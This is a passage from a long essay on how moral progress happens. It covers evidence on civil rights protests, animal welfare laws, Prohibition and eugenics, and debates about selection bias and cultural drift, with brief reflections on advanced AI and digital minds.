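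Opinion was more favourable when a question named both sides of a confrontation. In March 1965, state troopers attacked people marching for voting rights in Selma, Alabama. In a Harris survey that May, 48% sided with the civil rights groups and 21% with the state. PBS reports that the figures among white respondents were 46% and 21%. Yet when Harris asked about demonstrations in general in July, more people still said they had hurt the advancement of black Americans' rights than helped it.

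Black Americans judged the tactics more favorably. In a 1969 survey, 74% said marches, picketing and demonstrations were helping, and 10% said they were hurting. Unlike the white respondents of 1961, they had the laws of 1964 and 1965 as evidence.

### Measuring agenda, press and votes

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow estimated the effects of black-led protest between 1960 and 1972. He took most of his protests from a database that researchers had compiled from the New York Times index, with the date, place and tactics of each event. For violent protests, he also used a fuller list of events with at least 30 participants and some injury or damage. He counted a protest as violent only if protesters started the violence, so a peaceful march that the police attacked counted as nonviolent.

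The clearest effect of the demonstrations was on which problems the public thought most important. In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By mid-1963, after the Birmingham protests, 48% did, though the figure fell again almost as quickly. Many people came to think the issue urgent while most thought the demonstrations harmful.

To see whether protest led the news or followed it, Wasow collected 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers, leaving out the New York Times because his record of protests came from it. He then tested whether adding one day's protests improved a forecast of the next day's headlines based on earlier headlines. It did, and nonviolent protest predicted what members of Congress talked about. Influence also ran from Congress and the press to protest and opinion. A test like this can't fully establish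 causation, because if organisers timed marches to come just before Congress debated a bill, the marches would predict the speeches without causing them.

Wasow also compared 3,213 newspaper articles about a random sample of protests. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles about nonviolent events, and "shot" was about three times as common in articles about violent ones. Even when the police attacked peaceful protesters, coverage used more language about rights than about riots. He takes this as evidence that protesters' tactics shaped how the press presented their demands. Some of the difference may be accurate reporting, since an article about a shooting has to use the word "shot".

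Wasow thinks that civil rights leaders understood this and chose Birmingham partly because they expected Connor to lose his temper. The Encyclopedia of Alabama rejects this, arguing that the organisers wanted only modest local changes, because mass arrests had failed in Albany, Georgia, and Kennedy had so far been unhelpful. They changed tactics once a police dog attacked a protester and reporters took notice. On either account, publicity depended on Connor's reaction, which the organisers didn't control.

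To study the effect of protests on voting, Wasow compared counties across the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He counted a county as exposed if a protest took place within 100 miles of it in the previous two years. He measured support for black interests by the Democratic share of the vote, and checked his results in counties that were at least 90% white, where the totals mostly reflect white voters. Nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

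Places that have riots may differ from other places in ways that also affect how people vote, so Wasow used a chance influence on protest, the weather. After a gunman killed King on 4 April 1968, violent protests broke out in 137 places, nearly all within a week. People are less likely to gather in the street when it rains, and whether it rained that week had nothing to do with a county's politics. Wasow used rainfall to predict which counties would be near a violent protest, then compared their votes that November. He estimated that violent protest lowered the Democrats' share of the vote by between 5.6 and 7.9 percentage points in mostly white counties. Rainfall earlier or later in April, when there were few violent protests, had no significant relation to the vote.

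Those last checks make it less likely that rain affected votes in some other way. But a single week's rain falls over whole regions, so neighbouring counties are not fully separate experiments. A region that was dry that week may also have been turning Republican for other reasons. The rainfall estimates are also three or four times as large as those Wasow got by simply comparing counties, and this difference needs explaining.

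Wasow did not use rainfall to study nonviolent protest, because his data include only 18 nonviolent black-led protests in the four weeks after the assassination. His estimate of the benefits of nonviolence therefore has weaker support than his estimate of the harm from violence. Both estimates depend on newspapers having reported the protests.

He also simulated the 1968 election without the violent protests, using a smaller effect of about two points. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the simulations. This result is more speculative because the simulation removes King's murder along with the riots and counts every vote the riots cost Humphrey as a vote for Nixon, although the segregationist George Wallace was also running.

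Riots sometimes brought benefits. Wasow cites research which found that they led to higher welfare spending under some conditions, and other work which found that a riot in Los Angeles made voters more liberal on some education measures. Ryan Enos, who worked on the Los Angeles study, warns in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the results from 1968 to the present, because racial politics has changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive. Wasow doubts that his own findings extend to countries without elections or an independent press. They are therefore poor evidence about revolts by enslaved people, who faced no electorate that could turn against them in this way.

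### Whether attitudes changed for good

A shift of one or two points in an election is modest and might fade. In *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes*, Mazumder (2018) used data from more than 150,000 survey respondents to look for effects that lasted into this century. According to Pacific Standard's summary, *Civil Rights Protests in the 1960s Changed Attitudes and Voting Patterns*, he found that white people in counties that had civil rights protests in the early to mid-1960s were more likely to support affirmative action and identify as Democrats, and showed less racial resentment. Mazumder argues that the protests changed attitudes and that the change persisted.

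If he is right, a majority in 1964 could believe that demonstrations were hurting the cause while the demonstrations were slowly winning people over. But Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did Local Civil Rights Protest Liberalize Whites’ Racial Attitudes?*, note that he left out college education. Students organised many of the sit-ins, and college towns tend to have more liberal white residents whether or not anyone protests there. A county with a large college could therefore have had both protests in 1960 and liberal attitudes decades later without the protests causing the attitudes. They reanalysed his data with measures of how many adults had degrees and how many students lived in each county.

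Migration also makes the later surveys harder to interpret, because many respondents grew up elsewhere. A liberal family might choose a town because of its reputation. The evidence that protest put civil rights on the agenda is much stronger than the evidence that it permanently changed white people's minds.

### Courts, the Cold War and black voters in the North

Some of the movement's victories came through the courts. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, before the best-known protests. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, which made King famous, ended when the Court ruled against segregated buses, as ArcaMax notes. But a ruling did little where officials ignored it. Ten years after the schools decision, only one or two percent of black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. Protesters and lawyers also depended on each other.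 In 1956, Shuttlesworth led black passengers to sit in the white seats on Birmingham's buses, partly to produce a legal case against the ordinance that segregated them.

Cold War diplomacy gave the federal government another reason to act. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in Asia and Africa, and in 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that segregation was helping Communist propaganda. This helps explain why photographs from Birmingham worried Kennedy, but not why he waited until June 1963 to propose a major civil rights law, when the Cold War was already about fifteen years old. The protests made the embarrassment abroad acute by giving photographers events to record.

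The migration of black families out of the South also had political consequences. Most black Southerners could not vote, but those who moved to Chicago or Detroit could, and politicians began to compete for them. Wasow reports that only about 52% of black Americans, on average, identified as Democrats between 1936 and 1960, so neither party could count on their votes. This competition, like the parties' competition for women's votes, probably helps explain why enough members of Congress were willing to vote for the Act. But the migration had been going on for about fifty years, so it can't explain why public concern rose from 5% to 48% within months.

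The effect of protest is clearest in those months. Andrews and Gaby (2015) note in *Local Protest and Federal Policy* that most protests targeted local businesses and that the movement influenced national policy indirectly. The boycotters in Birmingham wanted Smyer's friends to open their lunch counters to Black customers. Kennedy had been cautious about civil rights, but he now faced riots, criticism from abroad, and demonstrations spreading to other cities. A federal law offered a way to address all of these at once, and it also applied to the city officials left out of the merchants' agreement.

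## Animals, who cannot protest for themselves

The campaigns for abolition, votes for women and civil rights all involved people who suffered under the rule they opposed, whereas animals can't campaign. An egg farm depends on its hens as a plantation did on its slaves, but hens can't put pressure on the farm by agreeing to stop laying. Humans who suffered none of the harm won whatever legal protection animals have, so moral progress doesn't always need the victims to protest.

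### The first laws

In 1822 the British Parliament passed the Cruel Treatment of Cattle Act, often called Martin's Act after Richard Martin, the MP who steered it through. Two years later, 22 people met in a London coffee house and founded what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA). According to the RSPCA's *Our history*, they included Martin, the clergyman Arthur Broome and the abolitionist William Wilberforce. An article on Readly (2024) describes the reformers of this period as evangelicals who saw cruelty to animals as "a stain on the British character". This resembles the appeal to national honour that Tam finds in the campaign against the slave trade.

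According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *The History of the RSPCA*, Broome planned to recruit a few prominent supporters and employ an inspector to enforce Martin's Act. A beaten ox can't go to a magistrate, so somebody had to look for offences. The work could be dangerous, and in 1838 an inspector, James Piper, died of injuries he received while trying to stop a cock-fight.

The early laws mostly restrained people with little power. Courts held that the word "cattle" in Martin's Act did not cover bulls, so bull-baiting, a popular amusement in which dogs attacked a chained bull, remained legal until Parliament banned it in 1835. Hunting foxes with hounds, a favourite sport of the landowners who sat in Parliament, remained legal in England until 2005. William Windham, an MP who opposed an earlier bill against baiting, had complained that it attacked the sports of the poor and left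 those of the rich alone. Earlier still, in 1635, the Irish Parliament banned ploughing with horses harnessed by the tail and pulling the wool off living sheep, partly because Ireland's Protestant rulers considered the customs of the Gaelic Irish barbarous. Passing a law against cruelty may require little conflict when the people who would have to change can't resist it.

### Cages and ballots

Argument played an unusually large role in the modern campaign against factory farming. In the early 1970s, a group of Oxford philosophy students persuaded one another to give up meat and published a book of essays on the treatment of animals. The psychologist Richard Ryder, who joined them, coined the word "speciesism" for discrimination based on species. The philosopher Peter Singer reviewed the book and then wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975), which many activists treated as their bible. These people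 changed how they lived because of an argument, which is some evidence that reasoning can change moral beliefs, but the example of a few philosophers doesn't show that it can change a whole nation's.

More people took part through ballots and petitions. In 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in close confinement, even if the farm is in another state. Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded* reports that 63% of voters, more than 7.5 million people, supported it. In Europe, organisers submitted a petition against cages in 2020 with about 1.4 million signatures. According to The Brussels Times' *EU’s new Livestock Strategy prioritizes competitiveness amid animal welfare concerns*, the European Commission promised to propose legislation by the end of 2023, but in July 2026 it was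 still explaining the delay.

By late November 2026, several further changes were under discussion, but none was final:

| Place | Proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Phase out cages for laying hens over 12 years, and end the routine killing of male chicks after five | Leaked draft, which the Commission expects to present on 9 December |
| United Kingdom | Phase out cages for laying hens by January 2032 | Decision expected before the end of 2026 |
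| United Kingdom | Stop using high-concentration carbon dioxide to stun pigs before slaughter | Consultation open until 21 December |
| United States | Stop states from imposing rules like Proposition 12 on farms elsewhere | In the farm bill that the House passed in April, but not in the Senate committee's version |

Details of the egg proposals come from FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*, details on pigs from Defra's *New plans to end carbon dioxide stunning of pigs to prevent suffering* (2026), and details of the American bill from IBTimes UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'* (2026). If the European law takes effect in 2028, the last hens could leave their cages in 2040, twenty years after the petition.

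These are also the second round of cage reforms. Small "battery" cages became illegal in 2012, and farmers replaced them with "enriched" ones, which have perches and scratching mats but give each hen roughly the area of an A4 sheet. In 2025 about 135 million hens, or 34.5% of the EU's flock, still lived in enriched cages. In *The Problem Was Never Just the Cage*, an essay opposed to all animal farming, HERBIVORE CLUB (2026) argues that such reforms, and the welfare labels on food, soothe the public's conscience and so keep up demand. This would be a kind of placation, because shoppers would stop complaining even though the hens' treatment still warranted complaint. That may be true of shoppers, though the essay includes no measurements, but the campaigners went on to oppose the enriched cages too.

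### More protection and more slaughter

While these laws were accumulating, the number of animals killed for food kept rising. The main source of figures is the database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which combines governments' reports with estimates for countries that don't report. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* uses this database and reports a total of 83 billion land animals in 2022, after sixty years of continuous growth. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* gives more than 85.4 billion for 2023, or over ten for every person. The number grew by 1.79% that year, twice as fast as the human population.

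About nine in ten of these animals were chickens. Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day* gives daily figures of more than 200 million chickens, 3.8 million pigs and 900,000 cows. The totals leave out the male chicks that hatcheries kill because they will never lay eggs, and fish, of which people kill at least hundreds of millions a day.

The number of deaths is an imperfect measure of moral failure, because someone who thinks it acceptable to kill an animal that has lived well will care more about how the 85 billion lived. But the new laws do little to improve most of those lives either. Proposition 12 covers veal calves, breeding pigs and laying hens. Chickens raised for meat, by far the largest group, mostly live in crowded sheds rather than cages, so a cage ban doesn't affect them.

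### Why farm animals gained so little

Animals have no voice and no leverage, but something else must explain why it is a crime in Britain to keep a dog the way farmers lawfully keep hens. Dogs can't speak either, yet British law protects them fairly well. Parliament has raised the maximum prison sentence for animal cruelty from six months to five years.

An obvious difference is that people profit from hens. Consumers' interest in cheap food probably explains much of the growth in slaughter, since few people would welcome a large rise in the price of chicken. It explains the slow progress on cages less well. The Commission's draft estimates that its egg reforms would raise consumer prices by about 0.53%. British egg producers estimate that a dozen barn eggs cost 5p to 8p more to produce than a dozen caged eggs, according to FarmingUK's *British egg farmers face cheaper import threat under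 proposed cage ban*. Producers have more at stake than shoppers, because they would have to pay for new buildings and might then lose sales to cheaper imports from countries that still allow cages.

Producers disagree about the House bill, however. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer, opposes it because he could lose the California market, where he gets about 5% more for his pigs. Grist's *Has the farm bill hit a dead end?* describes farmers raising animals on pasture who went to Washington to lobby against the same clause. Proposition 12 thus gave some farmers a financial reason to lobby for the pigs' protection, which pigs cannot do themselves.

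The ban on wild animals in English circuses suggests that animals' inability to protest also delays reform. The ban threatened the income of only a few businesses, yet the RSPCA says it took fifty years of campaigning. When the victims can't disrupt anything, a government can put off even an inexpensive reform with almost no consequences for itself.

Because animals can't speak, it is also harder to settle what they need. Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026) reports that the American Veterinary Medical Association supports overriding Proposition 12, whose requirements it calls "not scientifically based". The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, asked the association to withdraw its support, and pointed out that its letter seemed to be available online only on the pork producers' website. Freed slaves could tell abolitionists that they wanted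 land rather than a wage, but a sow can't tell the vets which side is right. Animals' behaviour can provide some evidence. For example, researchers have found that a hen about to lay will push through a heavy door to reach a nest. Anderson saw slaves' escapes to the North as the same kind of evidence, though in the hen's case a scientist has to set up the test.

The third possible reason is that people disagree about what animals are owed. The vote in California suggests that most people there think a pig's suffering matters somewhat. Far fewer think it wrong to kill a pig for food, and most large nineteenth-century humane societies accepted the use of animals and tried only to make it less cruel. Even the movement's philosophers disagree. Tom Regan holds that animals have rights, while Singer bases his case on their capacity to suffer. Some of the wider disagreement may be convenient, as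 Anderson's theory would predict, since animals cannot hold people to account. But a convenient belief can still be true, so its convenience is a reason to examine the case for eating meat more carefully but does not refute it.

Economic interest seems to best explain why dogs did better than hens. Animals' inability to protest helps explain why even cheap reforms took decades. Disagreement about killing animals helps explain why most campaigns have asked for better conditions rather than an end to animal farming.

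### Children and other people who needed advocates

Young children have also depended on others to protest for them, and the early history of their protection overlaps with that of animals. In 1874 Etta Wheeler, a mission worker in New York, was trying to rescue Mary Ellen Wilson, a girl whose foster mother beat her. Wheeler asked for help from Henry Bergh, who had founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. The case led to the first society for the protection of children. Britain passed its first general law against cruelty to children in 1889, 67 years after Martin's Act.

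Progress for children was also slow when adults profited from the abuse. In 1788, Parliament first restricted sending small boys up chimneys to sweep them. Master sweeps and householders largely ignored that Act and several later ones until 1875, when a new Act required sweeps to get a licence through the police.

Still, children now have far more protection than farm animals. Every legislator was once a child, most have children of their own, and an abused child may grow up to describe what happened. Mary Ellen testified in court once adults had brought her there. Relatives have also helped people with severe intellectual disabilities. In 1972, parents of residents at Willowbrook, an overcrowded state institution in New York, sued over its conditions, and the state eventually closed it. So a group may not need to advocate for itself if it has advocates who love its members or remember being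 one of them. Chickens kept in sheds of 20,000 usually have no such advocates, though dogs have many.

### Beings that cannot complain

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, draws a pessimistic conclusion from this difference. It considers whether people in a world with advanced AI would come to agree on what is good and be motivated to pursue it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if some mechanism reliably produced past moral progress, it might not produce the progress that remains. Societies became less cruel to many groups because those groups persuaded, protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do any of this, and neither can people who don't yet exist, although some theories hold that it is good to create more happy lives. They argue that many of the most important moral questions of the future will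 concern beings that can't speak for themselves.

The history supports part of this argument. If self-advocacy is a powerful way to end a wrong, the wrongs that survive should fall mainly on those who can't use it, as factory farming does. But factory farming's survival could also be explained by societies first correcting the wrongs that require the least sacrifice, since ending it would require far more than banning bull-baiting did. Self-advocacy was also never the only way to end wrongs, and children, dogs and Willowbrook's residents gained a great deal from other people's efforts.

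The history of animal protection is only partly reassuring for the argument about AI. It shows that moral progress doesn't need the victims' protest, but the progress was slow and still needed discontented people. Billions of hens were presumably dissatisfied with their cages, but no law changed until people who had plenty to eat became dissatisfied on their behalf. An AI system that satisfied human wants could leave the hens in their cages, unless those wants included better treatment for hens or somebody, perhaps another AI system, spoke for them.

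MacAskill and Moorhouse's hardest case is digital minds, meaning software with experiences or interests that matter morally, if such a thing is possible. Its makers could design it never to complain, and even to enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad. Slaveholders wanted something similar but failed with Douglass because of a few reading lessons, whereas a designer might succeed completely.

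The usual ways of detecting false contentment would then stop working. Elster's test of changing the options would reveal nothing, because a mind built to love its work might go on loving it when free to leave, and would have no earlier want that had shrunk. An open door revealed something about slaves and hens, but it would reveal little about a mind whose maker had chosen its wants.

It isn't obvious that such a mind would be wronged. If it really enjoyed its work, a person who judges lives by satisfaction would have no objection, and might think it crueller to build a mind that resented the same work. Someone who judges by capabilities, as Nussbaum does, could object that the mind had no real say over its own life. Its testimony couldn't settle the matter, because the designer could as easily have made it complain about a life that was going well. People would have to decide by argument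 how to treat it, and it couldn't correct them as freed slaves corrected the abolitionists.

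## Prohibition and eugenics

In January 1919, the United States amended its constitution to ban the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks. Around the same time, states were passing laws that let doctors sterilise people against their will. The reformers behind both changes were as sure as the abolitionists had been that they were improving the country. Americans repealed the ban within fifteen years, and hardly anyone now defends compulsory sterilisation.

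### How the Anti-Saloon League won

Campaigners against alcohol had a real grievance. Around 1820, the typical white American man drank nearly half a pint of whiskey a day. A wife whose husband drank his wages had little money of her own and few ways to leave him. Many women joined the temperance movement because of what they had seen at home, so they were advocating for themselves.

Campaigners in Oberlin, Ohio, founded the Anti-Saloon League in 1893, and it soon became more powerful than the older temperance groups. It drew its members and money from Protestant churches. It judged politicians only by how they voted on alcohol, and would support a candidate from either party, even one who drank. If each party could rely on 45% of the voters in a district, the other 10% could choose the winner, provided they were willing to switch parties over this one issue. In Ohio, for example, the Republican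 governor, Myron Herrick, weakened a bill that the League wanted. Wayne Wheeler, the League's chief organiser in the state, campaigned for Herrick's opponent in 1905, and Herrick lost while other Republicans on the state ticket won.

Events also helped the League. The federal government had relied heavily on taxes on alcohol, but the income tax introduced in 1913 made it less dependent on them. During the First World War, brewing looked like a waste of grain, and the brewers, many of whom had German names, looked disloyal. Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, and enough states had ratified it by January 1919.

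An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so the League had to win over large majorities of legislators. Whether most of the public ever supported the League is less clear, because there was no national vote. In November 1919, Ohio's voters rejected their legislature's ratification by fewer than 500 votes out of about a million, but the Supreme Court ruled that the legislature's decision stood.

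### Whether Prohibition failed

Prohibition's effects on health are disputed, despite its reputation as a complete failure. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* quotes a later commission on alcoholism, which found that problem drinking decreased substantially in the early years. Hospital admissions for alcoholism, arrests for public drunkenness and reported deaths from cirrhosis also fell. *Alcohol as cultural asset* agrees that drinking clearly fell at first, but adds that illegal drinking then grew and organised crime made a great deal of money from it.

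Observers disagreed from the start about the effects of Prohibition, though both sides may have been right about different years. *The Prohibition Issue* (1921), an article in a British journal, reported claims that illicit stills were everywhere and violent crime had increased, along with the reply that asylums had fewer patients and candidates who supported the ban kept winning elections. In 1926 the Moderation League of New York, which opposed the existing law, surveyed 602 police departments and found that violations had risen dramatically.

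Deaths from cirrhosis had also begun to fall before 1920, as individual states banned alcohol and the war restricted supplies, so it is hard to say how much the national law contributed to the decline. Knowing that would still not settle whether it was a good law. The same commission said that many Americans found it an "intolerable abridgement of personal freedom", and someone who agreed could think the law wrong even if it had saved many lives.

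### How its opponents organised

The first organised opponents of Prohibition asked for little. The wealthy New Yorkers who founded the Moderation League in 1923 thought repeal was impossible, so they tried to change the legal definition of an intoxicating drink, which covered even weak beer. The American Federation of Labor worked with them and set up its own committee in 1931. Its leaders argued that the Eighteenth Amendment was the first to take rights away instead of creating or extending them.

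In 1929 Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican, founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, which later claimed more than a million members. The organization mattered partly because the older temperance movement had claimed to speak for wives and mothers, many of whom now disagreed. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933 and sent the proposal to specially elected state conventions rather than to state legislatures, where the Anti-Saloon League was strongest. The conventions ratified it by December.

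*Alcohol as cultural asset* attributes repeal to the Depression, when the government needed money and could raise it by taxing legal alcohol. This probably explains why repeal came so quickly. But Sabin's group began several months before the stock market crashed, and the Moderation League six years before, so the Depression didn't create the opposition to Prohibition.

### The campaign for sterilisation

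Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Its American supporters were mostly educated and comfortable. The biologist Charles Davenport ran the Eugenics Record Office in New York with money from the Harriman railway fortune and later from the Carnegie Institution. David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University, and Margaret Sanger, who campaigned for birth control, also supported eugenics. In Britain, the idea attracted socialists such as Sidney Webb and H. G. Wells. Many of these people also worked for reforms that are still widely admired.

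Eugenicists had no personal grievance against the people they wanted to sterilise. Like the Manchester manufacturers who petitioned against the slave trade, they were discontented because of what they wanted for others, but what they wanted was terrible.

Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty states eventually had one. Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office drafted a model law that he hoped would survive a court challenge, and Virginia passed a version of it in 1924. To test it, officials chose Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old in a state institution for people they called epileptic or feeble-minded. Her foster parents had sent her there when she became pregnant, and she later said their nephew had raped her. Her lawyer, who had served on the institution's board, called no witnesses on her behalf.

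In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination and wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The third generation was Buck's baby daughter, who later made her school's honour roll. American authorities sterilised at least 60,000 people under such laws during the twentieth century, about a third of them in California.

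Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, use eugenics to show how people can come to accept something they would otherwise reject as immoral. Propaganda convinced many Americans that "defective germplasm" was spreading so fast that it endangered civilisation. If that had been true, sterilisation might have looked like a painful duty. The campaigners' error was therefore partly factual, and their confidence that they were acting for future generations made it worse.

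Some people objected to eugenics at the time. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a sterilisation bill in 1905, and several state courts struck down early laws. The English writer G. K. Chesterton published *Eugenics and Other Evils* in 1922. Some geneticists attacked the science, including Raymond Pearl, who had once been sympathetic. Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation in 1930, and Catholics lobbied against it in many states. In Britain, where Catholic and Labour MPs opposed it, the Commons rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931 and never passed one. Dissenters therefore argued both for and against eugenics, and in most of the United States its supporters won, though they were wrong.

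### An experiment on committed minorities

Researchers can create a small version of such a victory in an experiment. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Each typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. People could see only their own choices and their partner's, but every group soon settled on a single name.

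The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name, even when this put them at a disadvantage. This committed minority varied in size between groups. In groups where it was below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In every group where the minority was at least 25%, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, adding one committed person made the difference between failure and success.

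While most partners use the old name, anyone who tries the new one loses money. As people meet the new name more often, it becomes the better choice, and each person who switches strengthens the next person's reason to switch. A computer model in which people choose the name that has been most useful in their last dozen or so encounters predicted a tipping point close to the one found in the experiment.

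Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to apply everywhere, since it depends on factors such as how far back people remember. Participants also had no attachment to the original name, whereas people may be very attached to a moral rule. When the researchers biased simulated participants towards the original name, the minority needed to be only slightly larger, but this was still a bias about names in a model.

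Nothing in the design made the new name better than the old one. The minority won because it was stubborn and large enough, and it would have won just as well with a worse name. The researchers point out that a government could use the same effect by planting people in online discussions.

The Anti-Saloon League won differently, by changing politicians' votes without first changing what ordinary drinkers expected of one another. Someone who kept drinking in 1925 could still find plenty of people to drink with, which may be one reason the law was so hard to enforce.

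### Selection and hindsight

These cases show a problem with the evidence in favour of dissent. Suppose a country has 100 determined campaigns, half for good causes and half for bad ones, and one in five of each kind succeeds. Ten good campaigns and ten bad ones will win. A historian who studies only the good victories will find a determined minority behind every one, and may conclude that determined minorities produce moral progress. The historian's facts would be correct, but determined minorities would also be behind the ten bad victories.

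Abolition, votes for women and civil rights are famous partly because they succeeded and people now approve of them. Studying them can show how contention helps a good cause, but not how often it helps a bad one. This doesn't undermine step 1 of the argument about AI, which is only that the major improvements came about through contention. But it does make it uncertain how much a society would lose if contention stopped, because the society would also be spared some reforms like Prohibition. The argument depends on good causes winning more often than bad ones, or on their victories lasting longer, and nobody has the complete list of campaigns needed to check this.

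Counting which victories last doesn't fully solve this, because of the circularity in any list of moral progress. In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates the problem by imagining that moral values changed completely at random, like a person who tosses a coin to choose the direction of each step. Someone who measured how far each past age's values were from today's would usually find the earliest ages furthest away and later ones progressively closer. History would seem to have been heading toward present values, even though the changes had no direction. If Brown is right that abolition was not inevitable, today's values could have been different.

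One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested testing whether moral change is a random walk by choosing some early moral judgements and counting how often they had reversed, since a random walk should reverse more often than a process with a direction. *Testing Moral Progress*, on Overcoming Bias, quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argues that views on slavery, torture, war, democracy and many other issues have moved in a consistent direction for centuries, and that it is hard to think of an issue where attitudes have moved the other way. The sterilisation laws are one such issue, at least for a few decades, but Prohibition and eugenics are only two departures from a long trend and don't show that moral change is a random walk.

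Values can move in a consistent direction without improving. Robin Hanson, the economist who writes Overcoming Bias, explains Huemer's trend by wealth. In his account, nations' values vary along a dimension closely related to average income, and when a country suddenly gets richer, its values shift along that dimension. He also argues that people who were learning rationally would not change their minds in a predictable direction, because anyone who could foresee where the evidence would lead would already hold that view. This is a good argument about ideal reasoners, but real people who profit from a wrong may give up their excuses slowly, one at a time, which would produce a steady trend even though they were learning.

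*Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) argues more directly that it is reasonable to call a change progress if someone can state plausible criteria, such as protecting people's vital interests, and has good evidence that the change met them. These criteria still come from the present, but people can use them to criticize the present, which they couldn't do if they measured progress by how close a society is to today's. For example, someone who consistently applied a rule against needless suffering would praise the end of slavery and also object to factory farming.

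### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson doubts that activists should have so much influence over moral change. He thinks cultures used to evolve somewhat as species do. There were many of them, they changed slowly, and those with harmful norms died out or copied their more successful neighbours. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of his 2024 talk, he thinks this process has broken down because there are now far fewer cultures and famine and war eliminate fewer of them. Norms nevertheless change quickly, and on Overcoming Bias he blames cultural activists, "our greatest heroes", for pushing changes that mostly have nothing to do with whether a culture can survive. He calls the result cultural drift.

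In Overcoming Bias' *Our Slapdash Cultural Change*, Hanson adds that the few people who succeed in changing a norm may have spent only a few hundred hours thinking about it. They succeed because they are persuasive, which he thinks is only weakly related to being right, and there is nothing like a product recall if they turn out to be wrong. Overcoming Bias' *Your Conscience Is Not a Moral Oracle* recommends giving less weight to conscience and to activists who appeal to it, and more to market estimates of which norms will help a society succeed.

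Much of this describes the eugenics movement well. Its leaders were articulate, prestigious and wrong, and most of their audience could not check the science. But eugenics is an awkward example for Hanson's remedy, because eugenicists also asked people to set conscience aside for the sake of the population's long-term success, and Catholics who refused on principle were right. Hanson could reply that eugenicists trusted experts with bad data, whereas he would trust markets. Markets might give better predictions, but a policy correctly predicted to help a society grow could still be cruel.

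Buchanan and Powell's main objection to views like this is that survival and moral validity are different things. Norms that encourage hostility to outsiders may have helped groups survive, and norms that require respect for outsiders may put a group at a disadvantage. They also deny that a norm's long survival shows that it is useful. A rule can last because it benefits an elite, or because whoever breaks it first would suffer for it. Duelling continued after most duellists thought it destructive, since any man who refused a challenge faced disgrace.

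Hanson has a reasonable answer to the first point. Values can't do much good once the societies that hold them have disappeared, and he expects that whatever civilisation replaces this one will discard much of what people now care about. So even someone who rejects survival as a standard of morality has a reason to care about it. But his case then depends on a forecast of civilisational decline, and there is much less evidence for that forecast than for the harm done by slavery.

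A reader of *Our Slapdash Cultural Change* objected that audiences accept a new norm only if it makes sense to them. The reader conceded that this safeguard fails when people are lied to. It also failed with eugenics, even though many of its promoters probably believed what they said.

### What separates progress from change

The narrow conception of progress, which Buchanan and Powell call progress "in the robust sense", requires that a change make things morally better and that it come about through people's moral powers. They also accept a weaker sense that includes improvements people made for selfish reasons. The emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to most free men in his empire in 212, perhaps to collect more tax, and this could be progress in the weaker sense.

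Eugenicists and prohibitionists exercised their moral powers. They made moral arguments, worried about children and worked for years without pay, so their motives don't distinguish them from abolitionists. Eugenics fails the first requirement, that the change makes things better, but people at the time disagreed about whether it met that requirement.

For this reason, Buchanan and Powell also ask whether people were in a good position to judge. Judgements about progress are more reliable when people have accurate facts, hear from those affected and guard against predictable biases. *Buck v. Bell* fails badly on these points because the Court relied on false claims about heredity and the person with most to lose had a lawyer who hardly defended her.

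Parliament also voted to end the slave trade without hearing from enslaved people, so this test can't simply require that everyone was heard. It seems more useful to ask what the people who weren't heard would have said. Enslaved people would mostly have told Parliament to go further, whereas the residents of Virginia's institutions would mostly have told the Court to stop. The answer for Prohibition is mixed, because the law affected both men who wanted a beer after work and wives who needed their husbands' wages.

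Buchanan and Powell's other safeguard is to try a change on a small scale, where it is easier to observe and reverse. Several states had banned alcohol long before 1919, and their experience could have served as a warning. But alcohol came in from neighbouring states, so supporters could blame any failure on the neighbours and ask for a national ban. A small experiment can mislead when outside conditions affect its results, and the people who run it may draw whatever lesson they already preferred.

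### How the mistakes were corrected

The Twenty-first Amendment repealed the Eighteenth, so Hanson is wrong that there is never a recall process. Dissenters organised the repeal with much the same methods that the Anti-Saloon League had used. They also had votes, money and newspapers, and the Treasury wanted to tax alcohol.

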